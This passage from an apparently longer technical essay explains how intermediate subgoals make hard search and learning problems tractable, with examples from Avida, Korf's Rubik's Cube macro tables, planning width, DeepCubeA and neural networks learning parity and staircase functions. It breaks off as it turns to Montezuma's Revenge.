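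These thresholds probably depend on the mutation rate, which was 0.75% per copied instruction, three times the rate in the original experiment. At that rate, a function that relies on ten instructions would break in about 7% of copies, so a reward of 7.5% would barely offset the loss. At the original rate, it would break in about 2.5% of copies. A rewarded subgoal can still be lost if the reward is too small to outweigh the copying errors.

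The larger rewards for more complex functions also mattered, because 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. In the 111-step lineage, EQU's 32-fold speed increase more than offset the loss of AND and NAND. If every function had just doubled the speed, gaining EQU would only have cancelled the loss of AND, and the loss of NAND would have left the organism at half the speed it had two steps earlier.

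Subgoals can be harder to replace than they were in Avida. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) had a program wire existing logic circuits together at random and keep a new circuit if it came closer to one of a list of goals, or did the same job more efficiently. With a short list of goals chosen for building adders, the program produced a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. When they removed the full adder (which adds two bits and a carry) from the list, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, so the goal was useful partly because the program kept circuits that came close to it. Randomly chosen functions of similar size helped less, so a subgoal has to share structure with the target as well as being easier.

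Rewarding programs for coming close to the final goal may not be a substitute for subgoals. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with random 32-byte programs that had to evolve the ability both to copy themselves and to compute a polynomial. Programs that computed it correctly got more opportunities to copy themselves. Populations given only one polynomial failed unless it was among the simplest, and a graded reward for outputs numerically close to the right answer did not significantly help. A program can produce a nearly correct output and still need many changes to become correct.

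Cicala and colleagues then divided the same total number of programs among 32 polynomials and let 5% of pairings cross between groups. The populations solved many more of the tasks, including harder ones, because programs that had solved one polynomial could spread to another group and adapt. With no crossing, they solved only first-order polynomials, and when half the pairings could cross, they did worse on the harder tasks than at 5%. The researchers also traced which tasks' solutions had evolved into solutions to other tasks, and trained a new population on the tasks in that order. This population did markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one trained on easier tasks first and harder ones later.

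## The Rubik's Cube, where finished parts must be disturbed

In Avida, some lineages lost a simpler function just before they gained EQU, while others gained it without a large loss. But on a Rubik's Cube, a solver who refuses to move finished pieces again will get stuck, even though anyone can see which pieces are in place and putting a single piece in place takes at most three turns.

The standard cube has 20 movable pieces: 12 edges with two colours each and eight corners with three. A turn rotates one of the six faces by a quarter, a half or three quarters of a circle, so there are 18 possible turns, and each moves eight pieces. An obvious score for a cube is the number of pieces in the right place and the right way round. A cube that is solved except for two neighbouring corners twisted in place scores 18 out of 20, yet every turn lowers its score by at least six points. A cube that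 is one turn away from solved scores only 12. Hill climbing would rank the first cube above the second, and would then reject every turn from it.

The computer scientist Richard Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, tested four scores of this kind on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has only 3,674,160 positions, so a program could work out the exact distance of each one from the solved cube. The average was 8.76 turns and the maximum 11. One score counted correct pieces, and another gave separate credit for position and orientation. A third counted neighbouring pairs that were right relative to each other, and the last added up the turns each piece would need on its own. For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76. In the clearest exceptions, the positions that scored as closest to solved were further away than average.

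Korf concluded that any useful score was probably complicated. In 1997 he found one that worked for the standard cube. It used large tables of the exact number of turns needed to solve all the corners, or six of the edges, ignoring the other pieces. So partial progress on the cube can be measured, but not by which pieces are finished.

### Which subgoals can stay finished

In *Planning as Search* (1987), Korf distinguished three kinds of subgoals by how much they interfere with each other. Subgoals are independent if each move changes the distance to only one of them. The dials of Simon's safe are independent, since turning one doesn't move the others. Subgoals are serialisable if there is some order in which a solver can always complete them without undoing an earlier one. If there is no such order, they are non-serialisable, like the pieces of the cube.

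Korf argued that the conflict between subgoals in block-stacking problems comes from the choice of subgoals and not from the blocks. Suppose a robot has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off before it can put B on C. But if it adds the subgoal of having C on the table and then works upwards, it never has to undo anything.

The subgoals a person can recognise by looking at the cube are not serialisable, but it does have some that are. One is to get one turn closer to solved, which a solver can do repeatedly without ever going back. Korf points out that recognising when a turn has achieved this would take an exhaustive search or a table of all positions.

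*Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1983) shows that a solver can also finish part of the standard cube and never disturb it again. The solver first completes a 2×2×2 corner block, which contains four movable pieces, then solves the rest by turning only the three faces that don't touch the block. The 16 remaining pieces still interfere with one another, but the solver now has nine possible turns at each step instead of 18.

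### The macro table

Korf solved this with macro-actions, which he called macro-operators or macros. Each macro puts one more piece in place. It may disturb finished pieces along the way, but it returns them to their places by the end. If the solver counts finished pieces only between macros, the count never falls.

The macros form a table, with one column for each piece in a fixed order and one row for each way that piece can be misplaced. The first column is for the edge between the top and front faces. This edge can be in any of 12 places, in either of two orientations, which makes 24 cases. In one of these, the edge is already solved and needs no macro. If the edge is on the right of the top face in the appropriate orientation, the macro is a single turn of the top face. No macro in this column is longer than three turns.

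The second column is for a corner next to that edge. It also has 24 cases, from eight places and three orientations, but each macro has to leave the first edge where it was. Later columns have fewer rows, because fewer places are free, and their macros tend to be longer, because there is more to restore. By the last column, only two corners can be wrong, and both are twisted in place. This is the cube that scored 18. The column has two macros of fourteen turns each. One begins by turning the left face, which moves eight finished pieces and lowers the score to 10.

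The program solves a scrambled cube without any search. It finds the first piece, looks up that piece's position in the first column, and carries out the macro listed there. It then does the same for the second piece on the resulting cube, using the second column, and so on through 18 columns. The last edge and the last corner are then already in place.

The table has 256 entries, consisting of 238 macros and 18 cases in which a piece is already right, whereas the cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. The number of entries is the sum of the column lengths, 24 + 24 + 22 + ... + 3, and the number of positions is their product. Likewise, the number of settings to try was a sum for the clicking safe and a product for the silent one.

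One macro can serve so many positions because of a property Korf calls operator decomposability. Where a turn sends a piece depends only on where that piece is, so a macro for the sixth piece works however the remaining pieces are scrambled. Korf proved that a macro table also exists under a weaker condition, which is that the pieces can be ordered so that each move's effect on a piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it.

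The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame, meets the weaker condition if the solver places the blank first and the program describes the puzzle by listing where each tile is. If the program instead lists which tile is in each position, no order works, even though the puzzle and the moves are the same. There is also no known efficient general test for the property. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that deciding whether a problem has the property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

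To be useful in such a table, subgoals have to narrow down the remaining possibilities in a way that the next macros can preserve, but they don't have to look like progress. In his thesis, Korf also built a table for the 2×2×2 cube from randomly chosen intermediate states instead of the usual subgoals of solving particular pieces.

### The cost of finding the macros

A program can find the macros by starting from a solved cube. It applies a sequence of turns and checks which pieces have moved. If the first five pieces are back in place and the sixth is not, the reverse of the sequence is a macro for the sixth piece. A single search from the solved cube can fill the whole table, so the program doesn't need to train on scrambled cubes.

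Searching directly for long sequences would be too slow. Leaving out redundant turns, there are about 13 choices at each step, which gives roughly 13^12, or 2 × 10^13, sequences of twelve turns. Korf halved the search depth by looking for two shorter sequences that move the early pieces to the same wrong places. Carrying out one sequence and then the reverse of the other returns those pieces to their correct places. A twelve-turn macro can therefore be found by searching only the six-turn sequences, of which there are about five million.

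Even so, Korf's computer ran out of memory with seven of the 238 macros missing. The program built these seven by joining macros it already had. Most of them were fourteen turns long, although macros of twelve turns were known. The process took under 15 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the time. Korf showed that learning the complete table takes the same order of magnitude of time as solving a single scrambled cube by searching for the same subgoals without macros.

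However, the solutions are long. They average 86.38 turns, with a worst case of 134, and the average rises to 95.31 when the 2×2×2 block is held still. Mathematicians have since proved that 20 turns are always enough. The ten cube solvers whom Korf asked informally did no better than the table, needing about 125 turns on average.

Korf compares solving a problem to crossing a river on stepping stones, where the difficulty depends on the widest gap between stones and not on the width of the river. His figures allow the comparison for three puzzles:

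| Puzzle | Moves from the hardest position | Largest gap between subgoals | Macros | Average solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 30 | 14 | 35 | 39.78 |
| 2×2×2 cube | 11 | 11 | 75 | 27.00 |
| 3×3×3 cube | 20 | 12 | 238 | 86.38 |

(The figure of 20 is the later result. Korf knew only that it was more than 17.)

On the small cube, getting from one subgoal to the next can take 11 turns, which is also the most needed to solve the whole cube from any position. The subgoals therefore do not reduce the maximum search depth. The table is still useful because the program finds its 75 macros once and can use them on every later cube. This saving depends on having many cubes to solve and on moves that decompose. Reinforcement learners that pick up macro-actions from experience usually have no guarantee that their moves decompose.

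### The distance to the next improvement

Korf chose his subgoals by hand. Researchers in automated planning have looked for measures of difficulty that apply to whole families of problems. A planner is a program that receives the facts that are true at the start, the facts that should be true at the end, and the available actions. Each action requires certain facts to be true, and it makes some facts true and others false.

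Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by counting the actions needed in a simplified problem where actions never make anything false. In this problem, a robot that walks from the kitchen to the hall counts as being in both rooms. On the cube, a piece would still count as in place after a later turn had moved it away, so the estimate would leave out the interference that makes the cube hard.

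In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) asked when such estimates are good enough to follow. He studied 30 standard families of planning problems, known as domains, and looked for three obstacles. In an unrecognised dead end, the goal is out of reach but the estimate does not show it. In a local minimum, every neighbouring state looks worse. The third obstacle is a plateau in the estimate, which Hoffmann calls a bench. For local minima and benches, he measured the exit distance, the number of steps needed to escape.

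A planner called FF deals with both by searching outwards from its current state, first one step away, then two, until it finds a state with a better estimate. The number of states it searches grows exponentially with the exit distance, but not with the length of the whole solution. With ten actions available at each step, FF searches about a thousand states to find an exit three steps away, however large the problem is. But on the cube with two twisted corners, a planner that counted correct pieces could escape only by solving the cube, because no position has exactly 19 correct pieces.

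Hoffmann proved that 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of those 24, the exit distance from local minima stays below a fixed limit however large the problem becomes, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from benches also has a fixed limit, and in 7 of those 12 it is never more than one step. FF's search time grows only polynomially with problem size in these 12 domains.

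These results assume that the planner has the exact length of the shortest solution in the easier world, which is hard to compute. FF uses an approximation, though Hoffmann's experiments suggest that the approximation keeps much the same landscape in many domains. The results also describe only the benchmarks that planning researchers happened to use, and 13 of the 30 domains fail one of the first two conditions. Still, they help explain why programs were solving long planning problems quickly even though planning in general is intractable, since in many of those problems the next improvement was always nearby.

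### The width of a problem

An estimate can also fail because it was the wrong one to use. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) defines a measure of difficulty that does not depend on an estimate. Its search procedure explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any that are not new enough. The first version, IW(1), keeps a state only if some fact is true in it for the first time. IW(2) also keeps a state if a pair of facts is true together for the first time, IW(3) does the same with triples, and so on. The full procedure, Iterated Width, runs these versions in turn until one reaches the goal.

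With 100 possible facts, there are up to 2^100 states. IW(1) keeps at most 100 of them, one for each fact. IW(2) keeps at most 5,050, one for each fact and each of the 4,950 pairs, and IW(3) keeps at most 166,750. In general, the number of states IW(i) keeps grows at most like n^i, where n is the number of facts.

The width of a problem is the size of the combinations of facts that a solver has to keep track of. More exactly, it is the smallest number w for which there is a chain of combinations, each of at most w facts, that starts with one that is already true and ends with one that guarantees the goal. Every shortest way of achieving one combination in the chain must become a shortest way of achieving the next when the solver adds a suitable action. IW(w) is certain to solve a problem of width w by a shortest route.

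In Lipovetzky and Geffner's example, the goal is to get a buried block onto the table. In the chain, the top block is held, then it is on the table, then the next block is held, and so on down the pile. Each link is a single fact, so the width is 1 however high the pile is.

Putting one piece of the cube in place also has width 1, because each turn moves that piece the same way regardless of where the others are. Each of the 20 pieces has 24 possible combinations of place and orientation, which gives 480 facts, so IW(1) would keep at most 480 positions. By the same argument, placing k particular pieces together has width at most k. But the limit on the number of positions kept grows like 480^k, which is too large to be useful for the whole cube.

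To see how common low width is, Lipovetzky and Geffner took problems from 37 planning domains and split each one into separate problems with a single goal. This gave 37,921 problems. They recorded the first version of the procedure that solved each, which they call the effective width and which can be lower than the true width. Averaged over the domains, 37.0% of the problems had an effective width of 1 and 51.3% had 2. Only 11.7% needed more. (Because this is an average over domains, it is not dominated by Visitall, which supplied more than half of the problems and in which every one had width 1.)

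Iterated Width solved 34,627 of these problems, or 91%, although it uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached. Ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762 with the same limits on time and memory. A planner guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal solved 34,849, slightly more than Iterated Width.

Most planning problems have several goals, and Lipovetzky and Geffner concluded that most of the difficulty comes from this. They therefore added a procedure that runs Iterated Width until one more goal is true along with all the earlier ones, then repeats from there. As with Korf's macros, the search may break an earlier goal as long as that goal is true again by the end. This procedure solved all 50 test problems in the Eight Puzzle and 21 of 22 in the Depots domain, where the planner with a distance estimate solved 11. In Barman, where 91% of the goals had an effective width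 above 2 even on their own, it solved one problem out of 20.

The procedure has a safeguard that would rule out much of Korf's table. It does not stop at a state if the goals reached so far would have to be undone later, as they would for a cube with 18 finished pieces. Low width for each goal makes a problem easy only if the goals can also be combined. Korf drew the same distinction between serialisable and non-serialisable subgoals.

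### Learning outwards from the solved cube

Korf had no way to recognise when his perfect subgoal, "get one turn closer to solved", had been met. A neural network can learn to do this approximately. In 2019, Forest Agostinelli and colleagues used no human solutions when they trained a program called DeepCubeA to estimate how many turns a cube is from solved. If they had started from random positions and rewarded the program for solving the cube, it would almost never have received a reward, since fewer than twenty of the 4.3 × 10^19 positions are one turn from solved.

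They instead took solved cubes and scrambled them with between one and thirty random turns. For each scrambled cube, the program took the network's lowest estimate among the positions one turn away and added one. It then adjusted the network's estimate for the scrambled cube towards that number. The solved cube counts as zero by definition, so positions one turn from solved get the right target from the start. Once the network has learned those, positions two turns from solved get the right target too, and accurate estimates gradually spread to positions further away. They mixed short and long scrambles throughout training, so the progression from easy to hard came from the way each estimate depends on easier ones.

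The estimates are not perfect, so DeepCubeA combines them with a search that considers many positions at once. It solved every cube in its test set, and about 60% of its solutions were as short as possible. Its solutions are far shorter than those from Korf's table, but finding them takes much more computation, both in training and for each new cube.

In *Self-Supervision Is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2023), Kyo Takano simplified the training by having a network look at a scrambled cube and predict the last turn of the scramble, which a solver can then undo. The method balanced solution length and computing time better than DeepCubeA, with less training data. *Fast and Precise* (2022) returned to explicit subgoals. It describes a program that plans through intermediate positions at varying distances, using distant ones to save computation and nearer ones for finer control. The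 program did significantly better than other hierarchical planners on the cube, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on proving inequalities.

The number of random turns in a scramble is only a rough guide to its difficulty. One turn can undo another, and since no position is more than 20 turns from solved, a scramble of 30 turns always has a shorter solution. But short scrambles are reliably easy, and a learner needs those most at the start of training.

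The method also relies on knowing what the solved state looks like and being able to reverse every move, both of which are true of the cube. It would not help with Simon's safe, because anyone who knew the final setting of the dials could already open it. Where moves cannot be reversed, a trainer with a recording of one success can start the learner near the end of the recording and then move the starting point earlier.

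## Neural networks learning parity and staircase functions

DeepCubeA's network learned the cube in stages, starting with nearly solved positions. A network can also learn in stages from unordered labelled examples if the answer has parts that it can learn one at a time. Theorists use functions of random bits to study when this happens, because they can calculate exactly how strongly each bit is correlated with the answer.

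A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Gradient descent trains the network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, or loss, then adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent does this using one or a few examples at a time.

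### Why parity starts on a plateau

In the parity problem, each input is a string of d random bits, written as +1 and −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The answer is therefore +1 if an even number of these k bits are −1, and −1 if the number is odd. The same k bits determine the answer in every example, but the learner is not told which bits they are.

Suppose the answer depends on four bits and a learner has found three. The fourth bit is equally likely to keep the product of the other three or to reverse it, so the answer is +1 half the time, whatever the values of those three. The same is true of any smaller subset. The product of a wrong set of bits also agrees with the answer exactly half the time. A learner that has found three of the four bits therefore predicts no better than one that has found none, just as the burglar with seven dials right still hears no click.

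For gradient descent, this makes the loss almost flat. The hidden set affects the slope only through the average, over inputs, of the answer multiplied by the rate at which the network's output changes with each weight. That average is tiny unless the network already computes something close to the right product. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on a 2017 proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the variance of the slope across all possible hidden sets is at most F²/M, where F limits how fast the network's output can change and M is the number of sets. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, M is about 1.8 × 10^18, so the slopes for two hidden sets typically differ by no more than about a billionth of F. Rounding errors and the randomness of the examples easily hide a difference that small.

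Yet the examples contain all the information a learner needs. Each one gives an equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits belong to the hidden set. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the set from roughly d examples in about d³ operations. Gradient descent averages over the examples instead of combining them as equations. Theorists have designed special networks whose training imitates such algorithms, so the results here concern ordinary networks with random initial weights. If some of the answers are wrong, elimination also fails, and theorists believe that no efficient algorithm exists.

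Parity can be hard to learn even for a network that can represent it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do. At least three predict that the parity of a whole string is easy, because they concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights. In practice, small transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests that training did not find those weights.

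### Staircases and leaps

Now suppose the answer is a sum that includes the four-bit product along with three simpler terms:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄,

where z₁ to z₄ are the hidden bits. The network sees only the total. This function, called a staircase, depends on the same four bits as before, but z₁ now correlates with the answer by itself. Once the network has found z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to find, which does the same for z₃ and then for z₄.

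A rough calculation shows how much this helps. At the start, each weight is about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 for d = 100. When the answer is the four-bit product alone, the gradient for the weight on one hidden bit is proportional to the product of the weights on the other three, which is 0.001. Distinguishing such a small effect from chance takes about 1,000², or a million, examples. In the staircase, the gradient for the first weight does not depend on the others, so the network finds z₁ quickly. Once the weight on z₁ is large, the gradient for the weight on z₂ is large too. The network still needs on the order of a hundred examples, because every example also adds noise to the weights on the irrelevant bits.

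Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised this into a measure called leap complexity. When a function is written as a sum of products, each ordering of the products has a leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any one product introduces. The function's leap is the smallest leap of any ordering. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, starting with z₁ introduces one variable and then two, while the opposite order introduces three and then none, so the function's leap is 2.

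They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh example at each step, needs about d steps when the leap is 1 and about d^(leap − 1) steps when it is 2 or more. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Function | New variables in each term | Leap | Steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d | 100 |
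| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 6 | 6 | d⁵ | 10^10 |

The four-bit product needs about 10,000 times as many steps as the staircase. If d doubles, the staircase needs twice as many steps and the product eight times as many. As with the gap in the Jump function, each bit beyond the second in a leap multiplies the number of steps by d.

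Adding a single intermediate term to a function can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. Learning the product of eight bits should take about d⁷ steps, or 10¹⁴ for d = 100. If the function also includes the product of the first four bits, the leap falls from 8 to 4 and the number of steps falls to about 10⁶. The number of steps depends mainly on the largest leap, just as the length of a search depends mainly on its longest stretch without a signal.

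### What theorists have proved about the leap

The best-understood case is a leap of 1. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that wide two-layer networks, trained in a particular way on random bits, can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has a leap of 1. Nearly all functions with a leap of 1 can be learned from that many examples. The exceptions have special coefficients, such as ones that make the function too symmetric, which would almost never be drawn at random.

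For larger leaps, the 2023 paper proves that about d^(leap − 1) steps are enough when the inputs are drawn from a bell curve instead of being random bits. The proof covers certain sums in which each product contains the one before it. It also requires changing the training method to adjust one layer at a time and keep the weights within limits. For random bits, Abbe and colleagues proved a matching lower bound on total computing time, of order d^leap, for methods that learn only from noisy averages of the answer multiplied by some other function. Stochastic gradient descent uses individual examples, so the bound does not strictly apply to it. The general conjecture remains unproved.

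The staircase structure helps only a learner that can change its features during training. Linear methods combine a fixed list of features chosen before training, so finding z₁ does not make z₁z₂ any easier to find. The number of examples they need grows like d^k, where k is the number of bits in the longest product. With d = 100, they need on the order of 10^8 examples for both the staircase and the four-bit product.

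The conjecture also assumes that the number of hidden bits stays small and fixed as d grows. Suppose a function has a separate term for each of 50 bits, plus the product of 25 of them. Its leap is 1, because every bit appears in a term of its own. But Abbe and colleagues point out that, for functions of this kind, an ordinary network may find all the bits and still have great difficulty fitting the long product.

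### Plateaus and drops

When the products are large, the loss falls in sudden drops with plateaus between them. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on strings of 100 bits to learn the sum of the first bit and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The successive terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The network learned them in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, where d is the number of input bits. Because the terms are uncorrelated and equally weighted, a network that predicts zero has a mean squared error of 4, and learning each term reduces the error by 1.

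Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat even though it falls further away in some directions. Once the network has found the bits it needs for the next term, it fits the term quickly and the loss drops to the next plateau. The plateaus became more pronounced when Abbe and colleagues increased the number of bits from 50 to 400, keeping the function the same. (Their proofs show this pattern only when the leaps grow as training proceeds, so it remains open whether the pattern also holds when a large leap comes before a smaller one.)

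A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), *Hidden progress in deep learning*, a 2022 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, showed that gradient descent can gradually strengthen the weights of the relevant bits during a long plateau. This progress is hard to use early, though. In the setting of their proof, Abbe and colleagues found that if training of the first layer stops too soon, no choice of weights in the second layer gives a useful prediction. A plot of the loss would not show whether a network is about to succeed.

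A plateau need not be a local minimum either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a class of models shaped like a binary tree, for which there are no false minima, where every direction leads uphill, when training on parity. The loss can therefore still be lowered from a state in which the model has "halfway" learned the parity of n bits. But every downhill path from that state is of order n/2 or more, so the loss barely changes near the start of the path and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

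### Intermediate answers as targets

A staircase function includes the easier terms. For parity, a trainer can provide them separately by giving the network the correct results of intermediate steps and training it to predict those too.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, tested this with half of the bits hidden. They multiplied the hidden bits in pairs, then multiplied the results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. With 16 hidden bits out of 32, this gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 products, which they appended to the input in order. During training, the network predicts each product from the input and the correct earlier products, a method called teacher forcing. At test time, it uses its own earlier predictions instead.

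They trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. With 32 bits and no intermediate products, the network had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps. With the products, it learned the task easily. They counted the task as learned once accuracy passed 60%, but accuracy usually rose above 95% soon after a network did better than chance.

Counting the possibilities suggests why this works. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32. Each intermediate product depends on only two earlier values, and even for the last product there are just 46 values to choose from, or 1,035 possible pairs. The network therefore does fifteen small searches instead of one large one. Errors accumulate at test time, but Wies and colleagues proved that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. If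 each of the fifteen steps fails once in a thousand cases, the final error rate is at most 1.5%.

They also proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, needs a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d when it is trained with the intermediate products. Without the products, full gradient descent of limited precision needs exponentially many steps. The positive result extends to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the network receives the result of every elementary operation in a circuit for the function.

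Kim and Suzuki then proved that a single gradient update can be enough for this kind of training to work in a simplified one-layer transformer. At each step, the network must find the two earlier values whose product is the next one. The product of the right pair and the correct next value is always +1, while for a wrong pair it averages close to zero. With somewhat more than d² examples, the gradient is clearly larger for the right two positions, and one large update makes the network attend to them. Kim and Suzuki built multiplication into the network, so it does not have to learn that operation.

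Without teacher forcing, the network works from its own earlier results even during training, so an early mistake can make every later result wrong. Kim and Suzuki proved that the network then learns one level of the tree at a time and needs log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five updates for 32 bits. The training still compares every intermediate result with the correct one, and the proof also needs a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce useful results.

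In their experiments with 32 hidden bits out of 64, a network trained only on the final answer did no better than a constant guess in 350 passes through the data. Networks with teacher forcing or the filter solved the task. A network given partial credit for the intermediate steps, but neither of these aids, got much better at those steps. Its final answers never improved, however, and training eventually became unstable. Partial credit provided a signal of progress, but the network could not perform the early steps reliably enough to build on them.

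### Globality

The leap applies only to functions of independent random inputs, which excludes most of what language models read. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with how often each symbol occurs in the whole input, give a noticeable amount of information about the answer. If k is at most half of d, the parity of k hidden bits has a globality degree of k, since any k − 1 of them reveal nothing about the parity.

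A scratchpad, which is space where the model writes intermediate results before its answer, can lower the globality. For parity, Abbe and colleagues used the running product:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, and so on up to y_k,

where x₁ to x_k are now the hidden bits. Each result depends on at most two earlier values, so the globality falls from k to 2, and transformers trained with this scratchpad learn parity easily.

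They conjectured that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance at a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. In their main test, a model had to decide whether two points lie on the same ring, given a shuffled list of links that form either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. When they trained models to write out the path from one point, link by link, the globality fell to 3 and the task became easy. They proved the "only if" half of the conjecture for a variant of this task.

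Parity over the whole string is a problem for the measure. The number of −1s determines the answer, and the definition assumes the learner already has this count, so the globality is low. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) raises this objection, and the failures that Altabaa and colleagues observed suggest that it matters in practice. The objection does not refute the conjecture, which concerns transformers that attend to the input in both directions, whereas most language models attend only backwards. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) takes a different approach to full parity and derives a favourable guarantee for learning with intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them.

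### Removing the steps again

Writing out every step makes each answer slower to produce. Several papers from 2026 show that a network may need the steps only during training. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares small transformers on computing the parity of bit strings. Models that wrote out the steps were always right on strings of 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50% on longer ones, and giving them meaningless filler symbols in place of the steps did not help. Another group of models did not write out the steps but was trained to predict the running result at each position, and it solved parity in 15 of 18 runs.

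Another approach is to withdraw the steps gradually. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained a two-layer network on the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25, with 10% of the training answers wrong. They first supplied eleven hints, the running products of the hidden bits, and then blanked them out one at a time, starting with the last. At each stage, the network had to replace one missing hint with the two values that produced it. It eventually predicted the answer from the original bits alone, which networks trained directly never did. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked, so the network needed the easier versions of the problem here, but not in a particular order.

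They also proved that a simplified transformer can learn parity in this way. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar result with fewer stages by removing a whole level of the tree of products at a time. This takes log₂ k stages, so 16 hidden bits need four stages, compared with 15 when removing one product at a time.

Networks that stop writing out intermediate steps can become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps around after a fixed number, as a clock does. Transformers that had stopped writing the steps were often accurate on inputs like those in training, but on inputs drawn from a different distribution they succeeded much less often than transformers that still wrote them.

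### Who supplies the steps

The steps do not all have to follow one format. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers still learned parity when different training examples combined the hidden bits in different orders, and the number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to k, the number of hidden bits. Wrong steps do more damage. Using a model based on Kim and Suzuki's, *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) finds that the share of corrupted examples that training can tolerate is at most proportional to 1/k.

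The same paper shows that a trainer can sometimes remove the plateau by changing the inputs instead. If the bits are unbalanced, parity can become easy to learn without any intermediate steps. For example, suppose each bit is −1 a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.5. With four hidden bits, each hidden bit has a covariance with the answer of 0.5³ × (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.09, while every other bit has a covariance of zero, so the hidden bits can be detected individually. But this kind of mismatch between training and test inputs made learning from the intermediate steps worse, and larger shifts did more harm.

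The main limit on all these methods is that someone has to supply the right intermediate steps. To write down the first product for a parity problem, a trainer must already know which bits determine the parity, just as someone must know the silent safe's combination to reward each correct dial. The general theorem of Wies and colleagues likewise requires a trainer to have a circuit for the function before labelling its operations. Their proof for parity uses a number of intermediate results proportional to d, and they left open whether a few could give a similar advantage.

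This requirement matters less when people know a method and want a network to learn it, because they can write out the steps for it. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Maxwell Nye and colleagues on adding eight-digit numbers, in which a language model trained with the written working was right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 35% without it. When nobody knows the steps, giving the model space to write its own may not be enough. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues extended their proof about rings to transformers that have a scratchpad but are not trained on what to write in it, and these still did no better than chance.

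## Montezuma's Revenge and rewards that random play rarely reaches

A network that learns parity usually needs someone to supply the intermediate steps. In a video game, an agent can find some of these steps by itself, since every ladder it climbs takes it to a new part of the screen, but the game may not reward it for getting there. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about an explorer who collects keys and treasure in a series of chambers, gives so few rewards that it became the standard example of a game that reinforcement learning could not solve.

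To get the key in the first room, a player has to go down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull, and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of doing this as a product:

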